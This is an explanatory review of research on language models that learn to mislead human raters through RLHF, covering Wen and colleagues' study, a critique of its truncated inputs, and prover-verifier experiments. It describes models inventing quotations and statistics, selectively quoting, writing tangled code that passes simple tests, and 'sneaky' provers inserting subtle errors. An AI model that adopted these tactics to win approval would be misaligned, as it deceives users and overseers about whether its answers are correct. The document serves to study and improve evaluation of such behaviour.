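The main evaluation used 250 questions from each dataset, with outputs from the initial and the trained model. Readers saw the question, the two options, the passage and the model's answer with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Few people can read a passage of several thousand words in that time, so readers probably used the argument to decide where to look. Programmers had ten minutes for each program and could run it on inputs of their own. The interface blocked copying to stop them from pasting the code into ChatGPT.

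Raters did not know which model had produced an output. Wen and colleagues assigned each rater questions at random, without repeats.

The confidence scale ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, so only 75% and 100% counted as approval. An unsure rater therefore counted as rejecting the output, and an argument that moved a rater from "unsure" to "probably right" would raise the approval rate.

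A correct verdict in the reading task earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. In programming, the payment also depended on confidence:

| Verdict on a program | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fully confident (100%) | $9 | $1 |
| Fairly confident (75%) | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

These payments favour full confidence. If a programmer thinks a verdict has a probability q of being right, full confidence pays 1 + 8q dollars on average and fair confidence pays 2 + 2q. Full confidence pays more whenever q is above one sixth, and q should be at least one half for whichever verdict the programmer favours. Even at one half, full confidence pays $5 on average, compared with $3 for fair confidence and $2 for admitting uncertainty. A programmer who cared only about money would always choose full confidence, so the 75% ratings reflect caution that the payments discouraged.

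### Higher approval, more errors

Approval rose in all three comparisons, but correctness barely changed. Correctness fell by 1.8 percentage points for the model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences. The table gives changes in percentage points, and arrows run from the initial to the trained model.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
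| Change in approval | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Total rater error | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Change in error | +15.6 | +7.4 | +14.4 |
| False positive rate, both-wrong subset | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Change in false positive rate | +24.1 | +23.5 | +18.3 |

Wen and colleagues write in their abstract that the false positive rate "increases by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS". These figures are percentage points, and the relative increases are 59% and 62%. The QuALITY figure comes from the task-specific reward, but the general reward produced almost the same rise.

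The initial reading model has two false positive rates, 41.0% and 46.7%, because each is measured only on the questions that the initial model and a given trained model both get wrong. Each trained model therefore has its own baseline, so the changes are more comparable across the two columns than the levels are.

After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time even with the passage in front of them, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The wrong option in every question was the one that had tempted the most people in the original dataset, so it had some appeal even without a persuasive argument.

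A rise in approval could include many correct answers that raters had previously rejected. The published figures can be used to check this, because the gap between approval and correctness plus the total error equals twice the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted. In the Chatbot Arena comparison, approval rose by 9.4 points and correctness fell by 1.8, so the gap widened by 11.2 points. Total error rose by 7.4 points. Half the sum of these two increases is 9.3 points, so accepted wrong answers account for nearly all of the rise in approval.

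By the same calculation, if correctness in programming is treated as flat, the whole rise in approval came from wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, under the same assumption, accepted wrong answers grew by about 10.8 points and accepted correct answers shrank by about 4.8, so approval rose by only 6 points even though raters made more mistakes in both directions. This comparison has the smallest rise in approval and the largest rise in rater error, so a developer who used approval to rank the three training runs by risk would have ranked them badly.

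These results are hard to explain by leniency alone. More lenient raters would also have accepted more correct outputs, and in programming they had room to do so. Before training, they misjudged 31.3% of all programs but accepted only 29.6% of the wrong ones. If the both-wrong subset is typical of wrong programs, they must have been rejecting more than 31% of the correct ones. The pattern is closest to the case where only the false positive rate rises and raters lose some of their ability to tell right from wrong. The estimates are rounded and come from a limited sample, so differences of a fraction of a point are not meaningful, but the contrast between wrong and correct outputs is much larger.

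Raters also became more confident in their mistakes. In the reading task, they more often gave wrong answers a confidence of 100% after training. In programming, the increase was mainly in ratings of 75%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the programmers knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to declare any program free of bugs. The payments support this explanation, since raters would have earned more on average by giving fully confident verdicts.

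### Did the raters change?

To test whether a few unusually gullible people had produced the average rise in error, Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rates on the initial and trained models' outputs. Error increased for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. They then ran a paired t-test, which estimates how likely an average difference at least this large would be if training had no real effect. The p-values were 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively.

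The programming result comes from ten people and barely meets the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Nine of the ten got worse, which is more convincing than the p-value. If each person had been equally likely to improve or get worse, nine or more would have moved in the same direction only about 2% of the time. All these tests use total error, which includes rejected correct outputs, so they do not directly test the rise in the false positive rate.

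Raters do not appear to have put less effort into the trained model's outputs. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on each of its programs, compared with 540 on the initial model's, and wrote slightly more tests, which also differed more from one another. The readers used their full three minutes for both models. That rules out careless skimming, but it is weak evidence of how much effort the arguments required, because someone who needed five minutes would also have stopped at three. Programmers were also close to their limit of 600 seconds. The trained models' outputs may therefore have been harder to check in the time available, which would be part of the effect the study measures.

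### How wrong answers persuaded readers

Wen and colleagues asked raters to explain their verdicts and compared the explanations with the models' outputs. Both question-answering models invented evidence for wrong answers, but raters often found the initial model's invented evidence irrelevant or nonsensical.

One question asked about redirecting funds in relation to open access journals, which anyone can read for free. The correct option was that this could improve the publications overall. Both models chose the other option, that publishers would receive more money. The initial model argued in general terms that publishers could attract more authors and invest in their operations. The trained model offered what looked like quotations from the passage, with named researchers and precise sums, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the UK economy. A rater agreed with it, citing the statistics.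 According to Wen and colleagues, the model had fabricated this evidence. Even if genuine, it would not have supported the answer, because the sums describe benefits to national economies rather than publishers' income.

Selectively quoted evidence can be harder to catch than invented evidence. Asked whether a group of characters in a story were robots or aliens, both models wrongly chose aliens and quoted fragments of the story as evidence. The initial model quoted a remark about people being happy, which a rater recognised as irrelevant. The trained model quoted the characters' claim to come from beyond the stars, and a rater accepted it. Looking up that quotation does not expose the mistake, because the words are in the story. The rater would have to find the passages the model left out, and has little time to do that in three minutes.

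The trained model's arguments also contradicted themselves less often. When asked how the robots in another story felt towards humans, both models answered "neutral", but the correct option was "protective". The initial model wrote that the robots were programmed to be kind and helpful, and a rater pointed out that this was not neutral. The trained model gave only a quotation about machines that moved predictably and could do nothing but obey. That argument is thinner, but nothing in it obviously counts against the chosen answer. Raters who check whether an argument supports its conclusion will therefore reject the initial model's answer and accept the trained model's, although both are wrong.

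Raters sometimes noticed a weakness and approved the answer anyway. One rater read an argument that a journal used "green" open access because authors could pay for open access, with no definition of the term. The rater found the logic reasonable, said the term needed a definition, and accepted the answer with 75% confidence.

### How wrong programs passed the raters' tests

Incorrect programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, whereas those from the initial model typically failed the first. The trained model had no access to these tests, but it had been rewarded during training for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and raters also tended to write simple tests.

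In one problem, a list contains only the numbers 1 and −1, and each query gives the start and end positions of a stretch of the list. The program must determine whether rearranging the whole list could make the numbers in that stretch add up to zero. This is possible when the stretch has an even length and the list contains enough 1s to fill half the stretch and enough −1s to fill the other half, which simple code can check.

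The initial model's program sorted the list, then used a short function called "check" to make the decision by comparing only the two numbers at the ends of the stretch. A rater could easily see that this was not enough. The trained model wrote no separate functions. Its program sorted the queries by where they ended, kept a running total through nested loops and conditions, and answered the queries along the way. It did not account for rearranging the list, and it printed the answers in sorted order rather than the order in which the queries were given. These mistakes are easy to miss in such tangled code, and a small test whose queries are already in order cannot reveal the second one. The rater resorted to writing tests, and the program passed them all.

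The trained model's program, which fooled the rater, passed 26.8% of the full APPS suite's tests for this problem, while the initial model's passed 58.3%. Wen and colleagues give full test results for four such pairs of wrong programs, and the trained model's program did worse in two and better in two. Some of the accepted programs may therefore have been closer to correct, but the examples show that a program can become more convincing while its behaviour gets worse.

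Measurements of the code support the impression that it became harder to read. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions, which are named blocks that divide a program into understandable parts. They also had higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that raters look for first, such as code that might read past the end of a list. When raters found no such error and could not follow the logic, they had to rely on their own tests.

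The examples illustrate possible mechanisms but do not show how much each contributed. Wen and colleagues do not count how often readers accepted an answer because of invented evidence, or report whether raters approved less readable programs more often than readable ones. The readability figures compare the two models' incorrect programs as groups, so training could have reduced the number of helper functions without much effect on the verdicts.

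Developers who check for reward hacking by reading a few outputs might well miss such errors, since programmers who had ten minutes and could run the code still approved nearly half of the wrong programs.

An automatic detector might help if it could find signs of the error inside the model. The probe that had caught the sleeper agents is built by contrasting two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, answering "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Wen and colleagues replaced its simple scoring rule with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result, which was still little better than chance. They tested only this type of probe, so the model's activations may still contain traces of its errors. However, such a detector would have little to find if the model wrote a bad program without representing it as bad.

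These figures show that raters accepted more wrong answers from the trained models than from the initial ones, but comparing verdicts cannot show which part of the training caused the increase. Wen and colleagues attribute it to imperfect proxy rewards, while Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that bugs in the training setup may explain much of it.

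## Checking that training could have taught correct answers

Before paying raters, an evaluator should check whether training could have improved correctness. The model needs enough information in its input, and enough room in its output, to give a right answer. The reward also needs to score right answers above wrong ones. If neither condition is met, training can improve little except how convincing the outputs are. A rise in accepted wrong answers may then reflect a fault in the setup more than a general property of RLHF.

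Missing information limits how many questions a model can get right, however good the reward is. Suppose every question has two options, and the input lacks the information needed to answer a share u of the questions. A model that guesses on those and gets the rest right will score 1 − u/2 on average, which is 56% if u is 0.88.

Training with a reward that ignores correctness leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. In the earlier example, training raised the share of convincing answers from 20% to about 65%. Suppose now that half the initial model's answers are correct, and that correct and wrong answers are equally likely to be convincing. After training, about 65% of the answers in each group are convincing, and half of all answers are still correct. A rater who accepts whatever is convincing now accepts about 65% of wrong answers, up from 20%. The evaluator would record a large effect even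 though the training did not reward correct answers.

Chandna and colleagues argue that Wen and colleagues' reading task had both problems. They posted their critique on 1 December 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. A version also appeared as a blog post for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

### What the reading models received

Chandna and colleagues planned to extend the study by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They first re-ran the reading experiment from the published code, using the general reward model, and reproduced the original pattern, in which the proxy reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But in run after run, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. They then tested the initial model that Wen and colleagues had released with the code and found that it chose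 B 88.5% of the time, which Wen and colleagues had not known. If each letter is correct half the time, a model that always picks B scores 50% without reading anything.

The likely reason was that the training code kept only about the first 482 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so Wen and colleagues had to shorten many stories, but they used only about an eighth of that limit. Llama 3.1, which accepts 128,000 tokens, had come out a couple of months before they released the study.

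To find out how much this mattered, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o each full story, the cut version, the question and both options. GPT-4o first answered from the full story, as a test of its competence, and was right on 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions. It then judged that 88.6% of the cut training stories and 86.4% of the cut validation stories did not contain enough to settle the answer unambiguously.

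These percentages come from one model's judgments under a strict standard. The 56% figure is not a hard limit, because a shortened story or the wording of the options can make the right answer more likely without settling it. Correctness rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded it directly, which suggests that the model could learn something if that run used the same inputs. A more direct test would have a strong model answer the questions with the full story, with the shortened story and with no story. If accuracy is no better with the shortened story than with no story, the story text in the prompt does not help with the task.

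The reward models received even less, because during reinforcement learning the code passed them the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, but no part of the story. The task-specific reward model had also been trained on verdicts without the story. The general one had been trained on ordinary Chatbot Arena conversations, so it lacked information only when Wen and colleagues used it. In both cases, the reward could depend on an argument's claims about the story but not on the story itself. This is an extreme case of the partly informed rater that Lang and colleagues modelled.

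The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the human judges in Khan and colleagues' debate study had not seen the full story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help. In some versions, a second debater argued for the other option, and a tool marked each quotation that matched the story word for word. Without such a tool, a reward model cannot distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, and invented quotations were among the things that later persuaded the readers.

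### Cut problems and programs

The limits were less damaging in the programming task, where around two-thirds of the problems reached the model in full. The configuration allowed 768 tokens for the problem and program together and reserved 384 of them for the program, leaving 384 for the problem. Chandna and colleagues added an end marker to every problem description, cut the text at 384 tokens and checked whether the marker remained. It was missing for roughly 30% of problems, though their summary gives the figure as about 35%.

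The 384-token output limit might have affected the style of the code. A longer program loses its end and will probably fail even simple tests, so training favours programs that fit. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this encouraged dense code. They also suggest that a model with an incomplete description might add branches to cover conditions in the missing text. Dense code and extra branches would both make programs harder to read, and raters did find the trained model's programs harder to follow.

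Even so, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the programming result. Unlike the reading rewards, the programming reward contained some information about correctness, because a program that passes two real tests has done part of the task. Chandna and colleagues did not train a corrected programming model, but an evaluator could test the explanation on existing outputs by comparing the false positive rate for short programs with the rate for programs close to the limit. If the rate rose equally in both groups after training, length pressure probably did not cause the rise.

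### The rerun with full stories

For the reading task, Chandna and colleagues did train a corrected model, again with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering, whereas the original model had answered first and then argued for its answer. A second run, called an ablation, kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model, to isolate the effect of providing the full story.

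| Run | Language model | Story | Accuracy | Did the proxy rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | Llama 2 | Cut for the model, withheld from the reward | About 52% → 50% | Yes |
| Reproduction | Llama 2 | Cut for the model, withheld from the reward | Fell slightly | Yes |
| Corrected run | Llama 3.1 | Full for both | 49% → 72% | No, both rose |
| Ablation | Llama 3.1 | Cut for the model, withheld from the reward | Stayed near chance | No |

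For the same corrected run, Chandna and colleagues also report a rise from 36% to 70% during training. Random guessing gives 50%, so the initial 36% probably includes responses with no usable answer. Early in training, the model sometimes used up its token limit on reasoning before reaching a conclusion. The rise from 49% is therefore the safer measure of what the model learned about the stories.

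The corrected run and the ablation differ only in access to the story, but their accuracies are far apart, so the missing text clearly prevented most of the improvement this model could have made. The flat correctness in the original study is therefore poor evidence that RLHF fails to improve reading comprehension.

The ablation is much less clear about exploitation. Chandna and colleagues say in their summary that the reward hacking in the study's simulated part was "entirely due" to the missing information. But when their ablation reintroduced the missing information problem, it did not reproduce the original pattern, in which the proxy rose while accuracy fell. The cut and withheld stories were therefore not enough to cause that pattern, and something about Llama 2, the old prompts or their combination with the cut stories must also have contributed.

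Chandna and colleagues did not test the new model and the new prompts separately, but argue that the original result looks fragile either way. The pattern may not hold for other models if changing the model removed it, and may not survive even a modest increase in realism if changing the prompts did. That is a fair reason to distrust generalisations from the result, but it doesn't explain why the pattern disappeared. The runs cover three of the eight possible combinations of two language models, two sets of prompts and two levels of access to the story. None used Llama 2 with the original prompts and more of each story. Giving the story to the language model but not to the reward model, or the reverse, would add more combinations.

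Limited computing power explains some of these gaps. Each run with long inputs took eight Nvidia A100 processors about three days, and Chandna and colleagues could run only one at a time on an academic budget.

One change to the prompts is described as a minor fix but may matter more than that. The new prompts tell the language model that a fact checker will compare its quotations with the story, and tell the reward model not to trust quotations marked as unverified. If the ablation kept this marking, the reward model was warned about invented quotations even without the story, whereas in the original setup they carried no penalty. A run with the old model and the cut stories, adding only the marking of unverified quotations, would show how much of the difference came from the marking.

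The ablation's test for reward hacking was also narrow. Chandna and colleagues looked for a proxy that rose while accuracy fell, but the hypothesis of Wen and colleagues requires only that the proxy rise while accuracy stays level. In the original study, accuracy fell by only about two points. With 250 questions, a proportion near one half has a standard error of about three points, so an evaluator could easily mistake level accuracy for a slight fall, or the reverse.

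Most importantly, no rater judged any output from the corrected model. Chandna and colleagues reason that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, so the absence of reward hacking makes rater exploitation unlikely. But training can raise correctness and make the remaining errors more convincing at the same time. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the corrected run, while the false positive rate rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the human study with the same type of reward. Accepted wrong answers then fall from about 24% to 20% of all outputs, even though raters have become much worse at rejecting wrong answers. The proxy and accuracy would both rise, so only human verdicts on the wrong answers could reveal the problem.

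### The reply from the original authors

In a reply included in Chandna and colleagues' LessWrong post, the original research team wrote that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software such as trlx, the library used in the study. They granted that leading laboratories may have enough computing power to train on long inputs, but said that many other companies may not.

The relevant comparison is with pipelines that cut out the information needed for most of the questions, and the reply gives no evidence that these are common. Companies with small budgets probably do cut their inputs, but a company that could afford only short inputs could choose shorter passages or select the part of each story that bears on the question.

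The reply defends not giving the task-specific reward model the story as a simulation of realistic supervision. People with little time cannot check every answer against a long article, and earlier debate experiments on the same stories also gave the judge less information than the debaters. The reply adds that the setup was not meant to put the judge at an adversarial disadvantage.

This defence is a reasonable account of why a reward might be weak, but it doesn't fit the whole setup. The raters in the evaluation had the passage and three minutes to search it, so they could catch some errors that no reward model without the passage could detect. The defence also doesn't cover the general reward model, which learned from people who could read the prompts they were judging. And a shortage of rater time doesn't explain why the language model received so little of the story, since a realistic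 setup would pair a weak rater with a model that had read the text.

The authors also defend calling the misleading behaviour unintended. They describe the study as a model organism, a system that researchers build with a particular weakness in order to study it, much as biologists use laboratory animals. They say they designed the flaws in the reward but not the deception. They did not prompt the model to mislead anyone, train it on misleading examples or explicitly reward it for deceiving people. They argue that using a reward that a model can exploit is not enough to count as deliberate elicitation, since ordinary preference models and automatic scores would then count too. They think the effect on the raters was unintended because the reward models differ from real people.

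That distinction has some force, because nobody told the model how to win over a reader. But in the published study, Wen and colleagues wrote that the behaviour "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", and they contrasted their work with an experiment by Denison and colleagues, whose rewards had been crafted to be flawed. Denison and colleagues did go further, by steering their model towards particular kinds of known misbehaviour. Still, a reader of the study would not have expected Wen and colleagues to call the reward's flaws part of the design. Even according to the reply, intentionality is a spectrum and people may disagree about where to draw the line.

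A table of training data in the paper's appendix lists the inputs at each stage. For the task-specific reward model, it lists the question, the answer options and the answer with its argument. For reinforcement learning on the reading task, it lists only the question and the answer options. Neither entry includes the passage, so a careful reader could have noticed that the reward model worked without it. Chandna and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the paper never mentions the omission, which they take as a sign that it was a bug rather than a choice.

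However, the table describes the pipeline inaccurately. It implies that the language model trained without a passage, but the code supplied a truncated one. It omits the limit of 482 tokens and lists the programming input only as the problem. The main text describes QuALITY questions as having long passages and never explains why the reward had none. Wen and colleagues therefore disclosed part of the design where few readers would look, but they did not mention the truncation or discuss how either choice might affect the result.

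### Which conclusions still hold

The critique doesn't invalidate the raters' verdicts, because a fault in training doesn't change what the raters saw or how they judged it. The arguments fooled even readers who had the story, although the rewards that shaped them were computed without it. However, the panel was small, and as of early October 2026 nobody appears to have published a rerun with human raters on either the original or the corrected pipeline.

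The cause is much less certain. In the reading task, missing information is as plausible a cause as the proxy flaws that Wen and colleagues blame, because it removed most of the opportunity to improve by answering correctly. But it may not fully explain the result. A reward computed without the passage should have made arguments for correct answers more convincing too, as in the worked example at the start of this section. Instead, acceptance of correct answers barely changed with the general reward and seems to have fallen with the task-specific one. Wen and colleagues' explanation is more plausible in programming, where the reward tracked part of the task and most of the problems were complete.

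The least supported conclusion is that ordinary RLHF would have effects this large. Chandna and colleagues expect that the missing information inflated the results considerably, which is the reasonable default for the reading task until someone repeats the human evaluation. The two increases of about 24 points come from training with severely limited inputs and rewards assigned without the full text, so they should not be used as estimates for a developer whose models and reward models receive all of it. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed products trained on users' reactions, which they distinguish from the judgments of hired annotators.

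A reward can also diverge from correctness when the models have all the information they need. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on self-contained, competition-style mathematics problems, using verdicts from a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems when given them directly. The stronger model started slightly below that level and reached about 77% when rewarded for answers verified as correct, so it had plenty of room to improve.

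With the judge's verdicts as the reward, accuracy peaked at about 73%, then declined while the reward kept rising and the verdicts agreed less and less with the answer key. Training taught the model to answer correctly before it taught the model to exploit the judge. An evaluator who compared only the start and end of such a run might miss that accuracy had improved at first. The judge was a language model, so it is unknown whether people would have accepted the same errors.

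### Checks to make before hiring raters

Most of the faults in the reading task would have shown up in an afternoon's inspection. These checks cover them:

- Print a few dozen examples exactly as the language model and the reward receive them, after all shortening. Compare them with what the raters will see.
- Count how many inputs exceed the length limit. An end marker makes this easy. Count how many reference solutions exceed the output limit as well.
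- Have a capable person or model answer a sample of questions from the shortened input, from the full input and with the source text removed.
- Score correct and wrong answers to the same questions with the training reward, keeping length and style as similar as possible. If the correct answer wins only about half the time, the reward offers no guidance towards correctness.
- Tabulate the initial model's answers by letter or type, and count the unfinished ones. Repeat this during training.
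- Train briefly on the correctness reward, with the same inputs and limits, and confirm that correctness rises.
- Save several versions of the model during training and plot correctness beside the proxy reward, so that a late decline is visible.
- Publish the length limits and the inputs to every model alongside the results.

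## Adding control models to the comparison

Comparing a model before and after training cannot show that rewarding approval caused raters to accept more wrong answers, even when training could have taught correct ones. Reinforcement learning often changes the length, layout and wording of outputs in ways the reward does not target, and some of these changes make errors harder to find. A reward unrelated to human judgment might have had the same effect. To attribute the increase to approval, an evaluator has to train another model on a different reward and have the same raters judge its outputs.

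### Four models

A fuller design has four models, or arms, as in a medical trial:

| Model | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | No reinforcement learning | Gives the starting false positive rate |
| Proxy-trained model | Earns reward for a high score on the stand-in for approval | Shows the rise that needs explaining |
| Correctness-trained model | Earns reward only for passing the reference check | Shows how much of the rise occurs without approval in the reward |
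| Misleading model | Earns reward for convincing wrong answers, or follows a prompt to write them | Tests whether the experiment can detect misleading outputs |

The trained models should start from the same initial model and use the same questions, length limits, training algorithm and number of steps. Suppose raters accept 40% of the initial model's wrong answers, 45% of the correctness-trained model's and 60% of the proxy-trained model's. About 5 points of the proxy-trained model's 20-point rise would also have occurred with training for correctness, and the choice of reward explains the other 15.

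The misleading model is a positive control, a case in which the effect should appear if the experiment works. It matters most when the proxy-trained model shows no rise in false positive rate. Training may not have taught that model to exploit the raters, or the study may have been too small or its raters too erratic to detect the exploitation. The second explanation becomes less likely if the same raters accept far more wrong answers from the misleading model. Because researchers induced the misleading model's behaviour, its false positive rate does not measure how often ordinary training produces that behaviour.

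The models will also fail on different questions, which can distort the comparison. Suppose the initial model gets 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones wrong, and raters accept 30% of the wrong answers to easy questions and 50% of those to hard ones. Its false positive rate is 38%. If correctness training corrects the answers to 50 of the easy questions and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 46%, because most of the remaining errors are on hard questions. The evaluator should therefore compare false positive rates on questions that all the models answer wrongly. That set shrinks as models improve, so the study needs to start with more questions.

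### Wen and colleagues' correctness-trained models

Wen and colleagues included a model trained for correctness on each task and reported the results in an appendix. The reading model was rewarded only for choosing the right option, and the programming model only for passing every test in the suite. Raters judged outputs on 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had under the proxy rewards. Wen and colleagues conclude that flaws in the proxies led the models to exploit human weaknesses. They also take the gain in correctness as a sign that their training code worked.

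The programming result supports the paper's conclusion better than the reading result does. When a model trained to pass the full test suite writes a correct program, the program will usually pass a rater's own tests, so raters get better evidence. Programmers became more confident, and their confidence matched the programs' correctness more closely.

In the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen option, so training did not reward better arguments for it. Raters generally found the arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure", which the study counted as rejection. Unconvincing arguments lower approval of both wrong and correct answers. The false positive rate may therefore have risen only slightly because raters had little reason to believe anything the model wrote, rather than because they had become good at spotting its errors.

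The approval figures support the same conclusion. If raters judge as before, approval should rise with correctness. Where it fell instead, raters must have accepted a smaller share of the correct answers, the wrong answers or both.

This control also does not settle the dispute about missing information. The reading proxies scored arguments without access to the story, whereas the correctness reward came from an answer key. Replacing the proxies with the correctness reward both removed the influence of human preferences and supplied the missing information. Training another model on a preference-based reward with access to the full story would separate the two effects.

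### When training on correct answers makes checking harder

A model trained for correctness can also make raters worse at judging answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They took a GPT-4-family model that had been briefly trained on maths texts, including human-written proofs and derivations, and applied reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was right.

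The model became much better at solving the problems, but its solutions grew longer and solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was correct.

Kirchner and colleagues measured the effect on people by having contractors judge solutions from the initial model and from versions saved after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from every version, so a rise in the model's accuracy could not change the proportion of correct solutions they saw. After removing four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors. These totals also cover the models described below.

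Contractors could reliably tell the initial model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were noticeably slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports "nearly twice as many errors" on the heavily optimised solutions. The decline was greatest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a user most needs to catch mistakes.

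This reward included no approval signal, so the extra errors cannot be rater exploitation. An evaluator who compared only the initial model and a proxy-trained one could easily have mistaken a similar increase in errors for rater exploitation.

Some of the extra errors may come from how the study defined a correct verdict. The instructions told contractors to judge the validity of the whole solution, but the reference check looked only at the final answer. If a contractor rejected a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning, the study would have counted a reasonable verdict as a mistake. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines such solutions and compares a model trained on final answers with one trained on a rubric. Its researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find flawed solutions and tested it against human experts separately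 for each model. Gemini found 83.6% of the flawed solutions by the answer-trained model and 82.9% of those by the rubric-trained one. A study with several arms needs this kind of check, because a reference that errs more often on one arm can make the arms appear to differ when they don't.

### Training a model to be checkable, and another to mislead

Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep solutions readable with a prover-verifier game, an idea from earlier work by Anil and colleagues. The prover is a large model that writes solutions. The verifier is a model with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, and it scores how likely a solution is to be correct. Training proceeds in rounds:

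1. The verifier trains on a balanced set of correct and incorrect solutions from the initial prover and from earlier rounds. It learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. The prover trains on a separate set of problems, and a prompt assigns it a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role at random. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
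3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round from the original weights of both models. Because the new verifier has trained on the previous round's tricks, the sneaky prover has to find others.

The main version of the reward compares each solution's verifier score with the average for solutions the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. If the score is above average, the reward is the difference when the solution's correctness fits the role, and minus the difference when it doesn't. Otherwise, the reward is −1.

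Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds progressed. By the end, they did as well as they had with the initial model, though the prover now solved far more problems. Its accuracy improved about half as much as that of a model trained on correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026) give the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

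The helpful prover is evidence that rewarding persuasiveness does not always make outputs harder to check. Its reward depended partly on convincing a judge, and people checked its solutions more easily than those of a model rewarded only for correctness. But its solutions also had to be correct, and the judge had trained on misleading examples, two safeguards that ordinary RLHF usually lacks.

The sneaky prover is the study's closest match to the misleading model in the four-arm design. It was rewarded for fooling the verifier and prompted to introduce a subtle flaw. In OpenAI's example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. After one round, the sneaky prover set up the calculation correctly but gave 5 × 9 as 36. After three rounds, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 and then multiplied correctly to get 75. A rater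 can catch the first error by checking the arithmetic, but has to reread the problem to catch the second.

Contractors labelled a comparatively high share of the sneaky prover's solutions correctly, but that share fell over the rounds. The paper's abstract presents this decline as a result, while an appendix warns that it came from a potentially flawed pilot. In the pilot, ten contractors had a minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over about a month. They may have improved with practice or grown tired, and fatigue alone could have caused the decline. The main campaign avoided this problem by assigning solutions at random and limiting each contractor to four hours.

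The same pilot included a prover rewarded only with the verifier's score, the arm closest to ordinary RLHF. Rater accuracy did not differ significantly across its three rounds. This result is weak evidence about exploitation, because the rounds differ in how well the verifier was trained, and each continued until the prover's accuracy had fallen below 20%. The relevant comparison would have been between the initial prover and versions saved before that drop.

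A misleading model trained against a small verifier may also fail as a positive control. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes that could get past the verifier but not a person. An evaluator should try the misleading model on a few people before using it to test the full experiment.

### Why the two studies can both be right

Wen and colleagues found that correctness training raised the false positive rate only slightly, while Kirchner and colleagues found that it made raters less accurate. These results are compatible because accuracy (100% minus the total rater error) also depends on verdicts on correct outputs, which the false positive rate excludes.

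Suppose half the outputs are correct, and correctness training lowers the raters' true positive rate, t, from 0.70 to 0.55 and their false positive rate, f, from 0.40 to 0.35. Accuracy falls from 65% to 60%, and the sensitivity d′ falls from 0.78 to 0.51. Raters have become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, but they accept fewer wrong outputs, so f alone would suggest an improvement. The drop in accuracy, viewed alone, could be mistaken for exploitation.

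The answer formats would give the studies different false positive rates even if raters reacted the same way. Suppose raters can't follow 40% of the wrong solutions and accept 20% of the ones they can follow. If they mark the confusing ones "unsure" and the study counts this as rejection, the false positive rate is 12%. Kirchner and colleagues' contractors had to choose "true" or "false" and guess when time ran out. If the raters in our example had to do the same and accepted half of the confusing solutions, the rate would be 32%.

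The time limits and tasks probably matter too. A long, repetitive solution hinders a contractor with 45 seconds more than a reader with three minutes or a programmer with ten. A programmer can also run unreadable code, whereas someone judging a maths solution without a calculator has only the text. Nobody appears to have tested the same correctness-trained model under both sets of conditions, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

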